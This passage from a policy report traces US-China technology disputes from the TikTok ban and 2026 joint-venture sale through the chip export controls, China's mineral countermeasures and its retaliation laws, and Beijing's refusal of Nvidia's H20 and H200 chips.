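The lack of retaliation in kind did not limit the dispute, as India banned over 200 more apps in the next few months. Better relations did not end the ban either. TikTok was still blocked when the two countries resumed direct flights in 2025. Indian developers and TikTok's American competitors had taken over the market, with YouTube and Instagram both launching short-video services within weeks or months of the ban.

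### TikTok and the algorithm, 2020 to 2021

On 6 August 2020 Trump ordered a ban, to begin in 45 days, on transactions with ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. In the order he cited the risk that the Chinese Communist Party could obtain Americans' data, and reports that TikTok censored content on Hong Kong and the Uyghurs. He also cited India's ban on TikTok, so the American measure was partly imitation. He did not mention that China blocked American platforms. On 14 August he signed a separate order that gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American business.

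Two weeks later, on 28 August, China revised its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, for the first time in twelve years, according to Gulf News. MOFCOM added 23 items to the licence list. *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the two that mattered for TikTok: AI interfaces that respond to speech, and "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis". TikTok's value lay largely in the algorithm that chooses each user's next video, and a buyer would now need Beijing's permission to get it.

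A MOFCOM spokesperson said that the revision was a "routine adjustment" and targeted no company, according to CGTN (2020). But the day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who said that the new items might cover ByteDance's technology and advised the company to consider suspending its sale talks. CSET's translator thought the choice of an academic was deliberate, because it signalled that China might block the sale while leaving officials free to allow it.

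Both accounts can be partly true. The revision also covered fisheries, metallurgy, medicines and drones, which is too much for a ministry to draft in three weeks, but adding a few lines on recommendation systems would have taken only days. The revision gave China an export control that could block a forced sale, and a justification for it that did not depend on retaliation.

On 18 September the US Commerce Department set out the prohibitions on TikTok and the messaging app WeChat, as ChinaFile recorded, but federal judges blocked both before they took effect. Trump approved in principle a plan for Oracle and Walmart to take stakes in TikTok, but the deal was never completed. Joe Biden revoked the app bans in June 2021. China did not respond by removing recommendation algorithms from its catalogue. This is imperfect evidence of China's motives because the separate order to sell TikTok stayed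 in force, but China clearly saw a use for the restriction beyond responding to the measure that had apparently prompted it.

### The forced sale, 2024 to 2026

Congress revived the threat in April 2024 with a law aimed at apps controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. ByteDance had to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The law treats a company as foreign-controlled if, among other things, owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 per cent of it. A sale also had to end any cooperation between the American business and its former parent on running the algorithm.

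ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law on free-speech grounds, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices based their decision on the app's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the "vast swaths of sensitive data" it collects, a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025). The court took the law's purpose to be data protection, and its reasoning did not depend on whether China treated American platforms fairly.

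TikTok went offline in the United States the following night and returned within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law. He took office on 20 January and kept postponing enforcement for a year.

China used its veto that year. In early April 2025, American officials had a deal almost ready when Trump announced steep new tariffs. ByteDance then told the White House that the Chinese government would not approve a sale until the two countries had discussed tariffs. China was now using an export rule that officials had called routine in 2020 to bargain in an unrelated trade dispute.

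The two governments settled the outline of a TikTok deal in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said they had agreed to license the algorithm and have a partner run the American data and content-security business, and that China would "examine and approve" the technology exports, according to CGTN (2025). An investor quoted in the *Financial Times* called a licensing deal Beijing's bottom line (cited in Internet Governance Project, 2025). The framework also mentioned "reducing investment barriers", according to RTHK's *China, US reach framework deal on TikTok* (2025), but neither side announced any specific reduction.

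The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 per cent of a new joint venture (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*). ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit. Affiliates of its existing investors hold nearly a third, and the venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance (Axios, 2026, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*). The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

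Each government got what it cared about most. The United States moved data, content moderation and formal control to an American-run company, and China prevented the sale of its technology. It is doubtful that the deal satisfies the 2024 law, because an algorithm licence looks much like the cooperation that Congress wanted to end. But the law left that judgement to the president, and Trump had certified the sale.

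The United States then eased its restriction. The Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that TikTok was no longer a "covered application", a reading that Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked for its idea of ownership. On 11 August the White House budget office withdrew its 2023 directive against TikTok on federal devices, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). Governments have rarely lifted bans on Chinese technology products, and the United States did so here because the owner changed, while China had not unblocked any American platform.

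### Whether a closed market should forfeit access to open ones

The American government never cited China's own blocks on foreign apps to justify its TikTok measures, but many outside government thought it should have. Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", argued in *The New York Times* in August 2020 that China bans the foreign equivalents of TikTok and WeChat while its own apps enjoy open markets abroad. He would extend the open internet "only to companies from countries that respect that openness themselves" (quoted in Gruber 2020).

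In 2023, Moschella proposed that the United States announce that TikTok could operate only if American social media companies could operate in China on similar terms. Moschella thought China would almost certainly refuse, forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave, and expected it to sell. Moschella saw little danger of retaliation in kind because China had no American social media companies left to expel, and thought fairness would be easier to explain to the public than a security risk that nobody had demonstrated.

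The argument mixes the claim that a matching ban might open the Chinese market with the claim that the United States shouldn't go on granting access that China refuses, even if a ban doesn't open that market. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that stays open to a partner that always restricts gets 0 points a round, while one that restricts in turn gets 1. With those payoffs, Wu's rule makes sense even against a partner that will never change.

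Critics of a ban dispute the numbers. A reply to Wu in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that tit for tat works well "on the chalkboard" and badly in trade. Its main example was the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which provoked foreign retaliation and, by many economists' accounts, worsened the Depression. An open market also benefits the country that keeps it open, because foreign apps compete with Facebook and Google, so staying open against a closed partner may be worth more than 0. Other governments could cite a TikTok ban as a precedent for taxing or restricting American platforms, and American companies have much more to lose abroad than Chinese ones. The article instead recommended strict privacy law for every platform and joint pressure on China from its trading partners.

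*The Lessons of Tik Tok*, a 2025 paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, adds the political objection that a ban based on potential rather than documented harms would be a first step towards an American "Great Firewall". When TikTok went offline in the United States, more than 700,000 Americans downloaded RedNote, a Chinese app, in protest. They talked with Chinese users there, and China tightened its censorship rules in response. According to the paper, openness unsettled the Chinese government more than exclusion did.

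In the TikTok case, Moschella was right that ByteDance would accept a sale rather than lose the American market, and that China would not ban American platforms in return. But China could retaliate without a ban, because its export licensing rules let it hold up the sale and keep the algorithm. Moschella's plan did not allow for this.

Among the critics, ProMarket was right that the Chinese market would stay closed. Facebook, YouTube and Google search were still unavailable there after the deal. This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it seems, because the United States based its threat on security and never made the offer Moschella proposed, which was to leave TikTok alone if China unblocked Facebook. China's continued blocking does support Moschella's own guess that it would have refused.

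The ProMarket article's warning that third countries would imitate the United States has proved only partly right. Many governments removed TikTok from official devices, but few cited the American law as a reason to restrict American platforms, and several European digital services taxes predated Trump's order. The article also predicted that an existing social media company, probably Microsoft, would buy TikTok and increase concentration, which didn't happen. Oracle's part in the deal fits the article's other warning, that political connections would decide who bought the app.

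Quincy was right to warn about the public reaction. By late 2024 only 32 per cent of Americans supported a ban and 39 per cent opposed one, and two successive presidents declined to enforce a law that the Supreme Court had upheld. This is a practical weakness of reciprocity for an open state, because a threat to remove a foreign service is barely credible once 170 million people use it. India did remove TikTok from about 200 million users in a day, but that was two weeks after a deadly border clash. The comparison with China's firewall was only half right, since the American law let the app stay under new owners, an option China does not give the American platforms it blocks. By the time the deal closed, no president had used the law against another company's app.

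The outcome resembles Chinese practice in one respect. Foreign cloud companies operating in mainland China, including Microsoft and Amazon, have to license their technology to a local company that holds the permits and runs the service. Huang and Levy (2020), in *In Forcing TikTok Sale, the U.S. Is Taking a Page*, noted this resemblance early. They quoted a *People's Daily* editorial and Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, denouncing forced technology transfers in nearly identical language. They concluded hopefully that if the two governments could agree on how to treat TikTok, they could apply the same terms to Facebook or Twitter in China. The 2026 joint venture provides such a model, with local control of data and a licensed algorithm. China has not offered this model to an American social network, which might not want it if it had to operate under Chinese censorship.

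### The laws that authorise retaliation

During these disputes, both governments gave themselves general legal powers to act again. The United States did so on the day of the Huawei announcement.

| Measure | Adopted | Condition for using it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 13873 | 15 May 2019 | Technology under a foreign adversary's control poses an undue or unacceptable security risk | Transactions in that technology |
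| China's Unreliable Entity List | Announced 31 May 2019, rules 19 September 2020 | A foreign company cuts off or discriminates against Chinese ones, or endangers China's security | That company and its staff |
| China's Export Control Law, Article 48 | 17 October 2020 | A country abuses export controls and endangers China's security or interests | That country |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 26 | 10 June 2021 | A country discriminates against China over data or data technology | That country |
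| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 3 | 10 June 2021 | A country takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations | People and organisations involved, and some relatives and associates |

Trump's order (Federal Register, 2019) declared a national emergency over foreign information technology and let the Commerce Secretary prohibit almost any transaction in it. The order names no country, but defines a "foreign adversary" as any foreign government or person with a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US security. The TikTok order of 2020 rested on this emergency, which presidents have renewed every year, most recently in May 2026. The 2019 order has no reciprocity clause, so a foreign government cannot escape a ban by opening its own market, though the Secretary may negotiate measures that reduce the risk.

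The Chinese laws, by contrast, each respond to a foreign act. The Export Control Law says China "may take counter measures against such a country or region", as translated in the National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The Chinese wording is closer to "may take reciprocal measures", the translation in Prothom Alo's *China passes export law protecting national security, covering tech*. Article 26 of the Data Security Law has the same phrase. It applies when a country adopts "discriminatory prohibitions, restrictions, or other similar measures" concerning data or data technology, according to the National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). A foreign ban on a Chinese chatbot would easily fit that description. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law says "China is entitled to take corresponding countermeasures",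 as translated in Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021).

The Export Control Law and the Data Security Law both allow "reciprocal" measures, but neither limits how severe a response may be. Officials act "according to the actual circumstances", so the response may be harsher than the original measure or target another sector. The clauses give officials a legal basis for retaliating but don't require them to, so they deter less than an automatic penalty would.

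Only the Unreliable Entity List has a clear rule for lifting retaliation. Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), officials may give a listed company a deadline to correct its conduct, and they must remove it if it does so in time and repairs the consequences. That resembles the duty in international law to end a countermeasure when the breach ends. But a company that cut off Huawei to comply with the US Entity List could correct its conduct only by breaking American law, unless the US government lifted the restriction.

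Companies face a similar conflict under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against it. Clifford Chance noted that the law had no procedure for exemptions. A bank or chip supplier with business in both countries may therefore break one government's law by obeying the other's.

Not all of these laws were replies to Trump. China's cabinet presented a draft of the Export Control Law in June 2017, two years before the Huawei listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). The timing of the others more strongly suggests a link to US actions. MOFCOM issued the Unreliable Entity List rules the day after the Commerce Department published its TikTok and WeChat prohibitions. The state-run Global Times (2020) said that the list was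 "not openly aimed at the US" but cited experts who thought American companies were the likely targets. China's legislature passed the data and sanctions laws the day after Biden revoked the app bans. His conciliatory step did not slow them, but one day was hardly enough time for it to do so.

China first used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law six weeks after passing it. Washington had warned companies about the risks of doing business in Hong Kong and sanctioned seven Chinese officials there. On 23 July 2021 the foreign ministry announced "reciprocal countermeasures" (Svetlicinii, 2021, *China's first measures under Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*). They targeted six Americans and one organisation, matching the number of officials Washington had sanctioned. The six included Wilbur Ross, the former Commerce Secretary who had put Huawei on the Entity List.

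Even with these laws, China sometimes retaliated by quieter means. It punished Ericsson through state purchasing and Micron through a cybersecurity review, and cited no retaliation clause in either case. The clauses are more useful when China wants a foreign government to know why it is being penalised. China strengthened them in 2026 with regulations that gave the Unreliable Entity List a firmer legal basis, according to Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*.

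## Chips and critical minerals, 2022 to mid-2026

China has used its 2020 Export Control Law mostly to restrict minerals, and mostly during a dispute with the United States over chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, tightening the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. China responded with controls on metals that American industry needed. In autumn 2025 the dispute escalated within two weeks from a rule about subsidiaries to a threat of 100 per cent tariffs, and the two presidents then suspended the newest measures for a year. By then China was also refusing the chips that the United States was willing to sell it.

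### The American controls of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued two rules on 7 October 2022 and described them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules required sellers to get a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer. They also covered some chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

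A second set of restrictions, on chipmaking equipment and the work Americans could do for advanced Chinese plants, was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. Officials would normally refuse a licence to supply a Chinese-owned plant that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or finer (smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips), or the denser kinds of memory chip.

BIS justified its chip controls on military grounds, arguing that China used advanced chips to build weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and run autonomous military systems. The argument also applied to AI, because the chips that train a chatbot can also train a targeting system. BIS official Thea Rozman Kendler cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its use of computing power to monitor its own citizens.

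None of these reasons was a complaint about China's treatment of American chips, which it bought in large quantities. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS held a briefing the following week and quoted the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as wanting to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That aim left China with little to offer in return, so the two countries were already close to deadlock over the most advanced chips.

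Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, kept its Chinese customers by making weaker products. Asia Times reported that Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800 after the 2022 rules stopped sales of its A100 and H100, then designed the H20 after Washington banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023.

### From mineral licences to a ban

China first responded to the American chip export rules of October 2022 nine months later. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Both metals are used in high-performance chips, many of them for military equipment. IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items* records that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) cited national security. The rule applied to every destination. Three days before China's announcement, the Netherlands had published its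 own limits on chipmaking machines under American pressure, which probably explains the date better than the American rules do.

Officials left it to someone outside government to describe the controls as retaliation. A former vice minister of commerce told *China Daily* that the controls were "just the beginning of China's countermeasures", in a passage quoted by LexBlog. Xinhua had used a trade professor in the same way during the TikTok dispute.

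China's next response came much faster. The United States extended its chip rules on 17 October 2023, and three days later China announced export licensing for high-grade graphite, which battery makers need. It extended licensing to antimony, a metal used in ammunition and other military products, in September 2024.

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, along with advanced memory chips, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. China replied the next day with an order, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), that "in principle" barred exporters from selling gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, or any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Anyone in a third country who passed such goods on to an American buyer would also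 be liable.

*China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls China's December 2024 controls a turning point. They were the first Chinese mineral controls aimed at the United States alone, and the article describes them as the first direct response to technology restrictions, although it also calls the 2023 measures retaliation. The evidence for retaliation is strongest for the December 2024 controls, because China imposed them within a day of the US action and targeted only the United States.

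The ban changed little in the short run. American buyers had received no raw gallium or germanium from China for about a year, and Chinese antimony shipments had already fallen by 97 per cent after the licensing rule. CSIS therefore judged the ban largely symbolic. But the earlier licensing requirements had done real damage, as the price of antimony had risen by 200 per cent.

### Why China responded with minerals

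China could not withhold advanced chips from the United States, because it sold none that American companies needed. Its 2019 copy of the American Entity List had little effect for the same reason. But the United States depended on China for minerals. According to CSIS, China refined nearly all the world's graphite and supplied 63 per cent of American antimony imports. Processing matters more than mining here, because ore from elsewhere often goes to China for refining. Like the United States, China used export licences, but it applied them to minerals instead of chips.

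China withheld simple chips once, in October 2025. It stopped exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers soon ran short of Nexperia's cheap chips.

When governments retaliate in a different sector, the two sides have no common measure of harm. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. That is small compared with Nvidia's potential sales in China, but neither figure measures what the governments care about, which is military strength and a lead in AI.

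Mineral restrictions also lose force over time, because each one gives buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. CSIS pointed to graphite in Madagascar, Mozambique and Tanzania, and to a tungsten mine in South Korea with 45 per cent of its output promised to the United States. New refineries take years to build, however, so a sudden halt in supply still harms buyers.

### The subsidiary rule and the rare-earth rules

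In 2025 the mineral controls became part of a wider trade war. In February, on the day a new American tariff took effect, China began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium and some other metals. In April, two days after Trump announced much larger tariffs, it did the same for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives. China imposed these controls in response to tariffs, not chip rules. They were the first to cause rapid shortages in American factories, especially at carmakers.

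The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a loophole in its Entity List. Listed Chinese companies had often been able to keep buying American technology through unlisted subsidiaries. Under what became known as the Affiliates Rule, summarised in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies automatically fell under the same restrictions. The rule added listed owners' stakes together, so it covered a firm with two listed owners holding 30 per cent each. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) complained that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

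Ten days later, on 9 October, MOFCOM announced six sets of controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. The most ambitious, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), would have applied to goods made entirely outside China. From 1 December, foreign manufacturers would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Such a part made in Korea and worth $1,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Foreign-made magnets would also have needed one if their makers had used Chinese processing technology.

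The Chinese rules covered different goods but closely copied legal techniques that American officials had used on China for years. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) pointed out that US law also reaches foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The Chinese notice refused exports to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by a blacklisted parent, the same threshold as in the Affiliates Rule. It required case-by-case review for anyone making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, close to the American threshold of 2022, and for research on AI with potential military uses. A companion notice treated sharing rare-earth technology with foreigners inside China as an export, which matches the American concept of a deemed export.

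MOFCOM gave two accounts of its motives for the rare earth controls. According to Mayer Brown, a spokesman first presented them as a response to diversion to military users and to the Affiliates Rule. A few days later, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025), the ministry described them as a normal refinement of its system and said it had notified other governments in advance. In the same remarks, it called China's new port fees on American ships "countermeasures" to American port fees and listed the Affiliates Rule among its grievances. It probably avoided the word "countermeasures" for the rare earth controls because it was defending them as non-proliferation policy, and calling them a reprisal would have weakened that defense.

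The refinement explanation is partly true. Six detailed notices with technical annexes take more than ten days to write, especially when a national holiday takes up most of that time, so the officials must have had drafts ready. They most likely timed the publication in response to the Affiliates Rule, which was announced soon after trade talks in Madrid had gone well.

Trump responded a day later by announcing 100 per cent tariffs and export controls on "all critical software", and China promised to retaliate again, as Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reported. Neither government followed Axelrod's advice to retaliate mildly.

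### The truce of late 2025

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to de-escalate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the terms. China agreed to suspend the October controls, issue general licences for several minerals and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points.

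The suspensions had end dates, and many older measures were not part of them. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Chinese ones.

| Measure | Status after the truce |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 |
| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | Suspended from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, December 2024 | Suspended from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |
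| China's ban on dual-use sales to US military users, December 2024 | In force |
| China's licensing of tungsten, indium and others, February 2025 | In force |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, 2022 to 2024 | In force |

The Affiliates Rule and the October notices ended together, which is what we would expect whether the notices were retaliation or a bargaining chip. But China also suspended its December 2024 mineral ban, even though the American chip controls that had provoked it stayed in place. Beijing had evidently stopped treating the ban as a penalty for those controls and was willing to trade it for relief on tariffs and subsidiaries.

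None of China's mineral measures before 2025 led the United States to relax its export controls. The threat to rare-earth supplies did, because losing them could stop factories within weeks. But the United States suspended only a month-old rule, and BIS estimated that the suspension would save companies 245 licence applications in a year. The controls on chips and chipmaking machines remained, so the truce returned the chip dispute roughly to where it had stood in the summer.

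The White House was too optimistic when it announced that China's general licences amounted to the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. At Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China again had to promise to address American shortages, this time of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Indium is on China's February 2025 control list, and yttrium and scandium are on the April 2025 list. The truce had left both lists in force.

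Both governments also used the pause to prepare for its end. Washington opened trade investigations in March 2026 into Chinese overcapacity and forced labour. In April China adopted regulations that let officials investigate foreign companies for discriminating against Chinese suppliers, and it discussed limiting sales of solar manufacturing equipment to the United States. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, described the Chinese thinking as "if you want peace, prepare for war", as quoted in Odisha Bytes' *Beijing Retaliates Against US Curbs; Forces AI Chip Swap, Bars US-Israel Software*.

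### China turns down the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed the decision in July, but within weeks Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained the change of policy on CNBC. He said that China would get only America's "fourth best" chips, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and three regulators stepped up their efforts to discourage purchases.

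On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had reviewed Micron, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. By 12 August officials had sent many companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strictest guidance on government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

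In September Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, and accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law. Customs officers then began strict checks at major ports, first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both made to comply with American rules (OODA Loop's *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*). The checks later covered all advanced chips, including those smuggled in against American law (Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*), so for a while Chinese customs was helping to enforce American export controls.

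On 5 November, less than a week after the truce, it became public that China was requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. State-funded projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel orders for them (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. This procurement ban did not cover data centres that companies paid for themselves.

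### The H200 at the border

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 per cent charge. The formal rule followed on 13 January 2026. The heise article *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in* lists its conditions. Sales could not reduce supplies for American buyers, and the chips had to pass tests in the United States. Chinese buyers had to identify customers who would use the chips online. China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers.

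According to The Standard, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The orders were worth about $54 billion.

*China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) reported that officials in Beijing asked some companies to pause their orders in early January, before the American rule was final. On the day Washington published the rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That same week, customs authorities told their agents that the chips could not enter the country. They gave no reasons and did not say how long this would last. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that it was "basically a ban for now".

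Two weeks later Beijing partly relented, letting ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent order more than 400,000 H200s in total while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China (TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026)). The approvals required companies to buy Nvidia and Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30, according to MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026). If the ratio applies to the number of chips, buying 400,000 H200s would require buying about 170,000 Chinese chips.

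Buyers had permission to order H200s, but American security reviews delayed exports, and Asia Times reported in May 2026 that none had yet reached China. On 15 May, as Trump's delegation left Beijing, Chinese customs also began blocking the RTX 5090D V2, an Nvidia gaming card that hobbyists and small developers use to run AI models at home.

### The ban on foreign security software

In January 2026, in the same week as the customs order, Chinese authorities told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. Firstpost's *China tells tech firms to ditch US, Israeli cyber software* (2026) named many of them, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, CrowdStrike and Check Point. Officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. They published no notice, as with the H200.

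The worry is reasonable, because security software has deep access to the computers it protects and many of its makers employ former intelligence officers. For the same reason, the United States removed the products of Kaspersky, a Russian company, from government networks in 2017 and banned their sale in 2024. But CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty had little or no business in China, so banning them protected hardly anyone. Several of the listed firms had published accusations of Chinese hacking, and displeasure at these may have influenced the choice. No American restriction on Chinese security software that month explains the timing. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) treated the chip curbs and the software ban as part of a drive for self-sufficiency, which is a more natural reading than retaliation.

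### Why China refused the chips

Retaliation is a poor explanation for most of this, because China's refusals followed American concessions. If China had been acting tit for tat, it would have responded to the reopening of H20 sales by letting its companies buy the chips. Lutnick's remarks help explain why officials moved against the H20 so quickly, but according to OODA Loop, China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years. The truce was also supposed to end Chinese retaliation against American chipmakers, so measures meant only as a penalty should have ended with it. Instead, the data-centre order became public that same week, and the H200 order came ten weeks later.

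Distrust of the chips only partly explains China's restrictions on them. American lawmakers had proposed tracking functions, and the H200 rule would have required the chips to go through American tests and customer lists to be given to American officials. This may explain why the August notices were strictest about government and security work. But if the Chinese government had been convinced that the chips had back doors, it would probably not have let the country's three largest internet companies order 400,000 of them.

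The bargaining explanation relies on the timing of China's decisions and the vagueness of its order. An unpublished order is easy to reverse, and Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the January approvals as a sign of rapprochement before Trump's visit. But if Beijing was holding back the H200 as leverage for the summit, it made little use of that leverage. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls there, and China blocked another Nvidia product on the day the Americans left.

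Protecting Chinese chipmakers is the motive that fits the most facts. The data-centre order reserved a large market for them, and the purchase ratio gave them a share of the rest. Since late 2025 China has also required chipmakers that expand to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to Odisha Bytes. Chinese companies would not have switched to domestic chips on their own, because their engineers write programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another is slow and expensive (The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*). Lutnick had said this dependence was the goal of American policy. If China's government believed him, it had good reason to decline even a safe, cheap H20.

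China seems to prefer keeping out any foreign chip that its own companies can nearly match. By early 2026, Huawei's products had caught up with the H20 but were far behind the H200, and Beijing allowed a limited number of H200 orders after refusing the H20. The gaming card does not fit this pattern, since the best Chinese cards were much slower than Nvidia's. But it gave small developers a way to avoid buying domestic AI chips, which may be why customs stopped it.

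### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese demand for Nvidia chips. Chinese companies ordered two million H200s, an older model than the Blackwell chips that Washington still barred them from buying. The *Financial Times* estimated that smugglers had earlier brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips in three months of 2025, which suggests that buyers could not get equivalent chips at home. Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that importing advanced chips could ease the pressure on AI research. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, concluded in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that "the top AI players still need Nvidia chips to keep pace".

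Export controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than those on chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, attributes China's lack of some of the most advanced equipment to these controls. Without that equipment, Chinese factories struggle to produce good AI chips in quantity, no matter how much the government spends or how many customers it compels to buy them.

*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues, by contrast, that American controls spurred the Chinese investment and innovation in chips that they were meant to constrain. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had no commercial reason to buy Huawei's inferior chips. By late 2025 Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to investingLive (2025). Developers may also have learned to economise because chips were scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek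 trained the model behind its chatbot, which caused a sensation in January 2025, on H800s, the weakened chips that Washington banned in October 2023.

Nvidia's fall to zero in China proves less than it seems to, because two governments' orders caused it while Chinese companies were still trying to buy. China was already spending heavily on its own chips before 2022, and the treatment of Huawei from 2019 had given it a strong reason to. The controls probably sped up this effort, but nobody can measure by how much. DeepSeek's success is evidence that the controls did not stop Chinese AI, though the company might have done more with better chips, and the H800s it used were legal to import when Nvidia sold them.

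The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that Chinese companies had less computing power than they would have bought, despite smuggling and renting chips abroad. Over ten or fifteen years, the guaranteed demand for China's domestic chips may matter more than this shortage. People who expect the next few years of AI to settle the balance of power will accept that risk, but those who expect a long competition may not.

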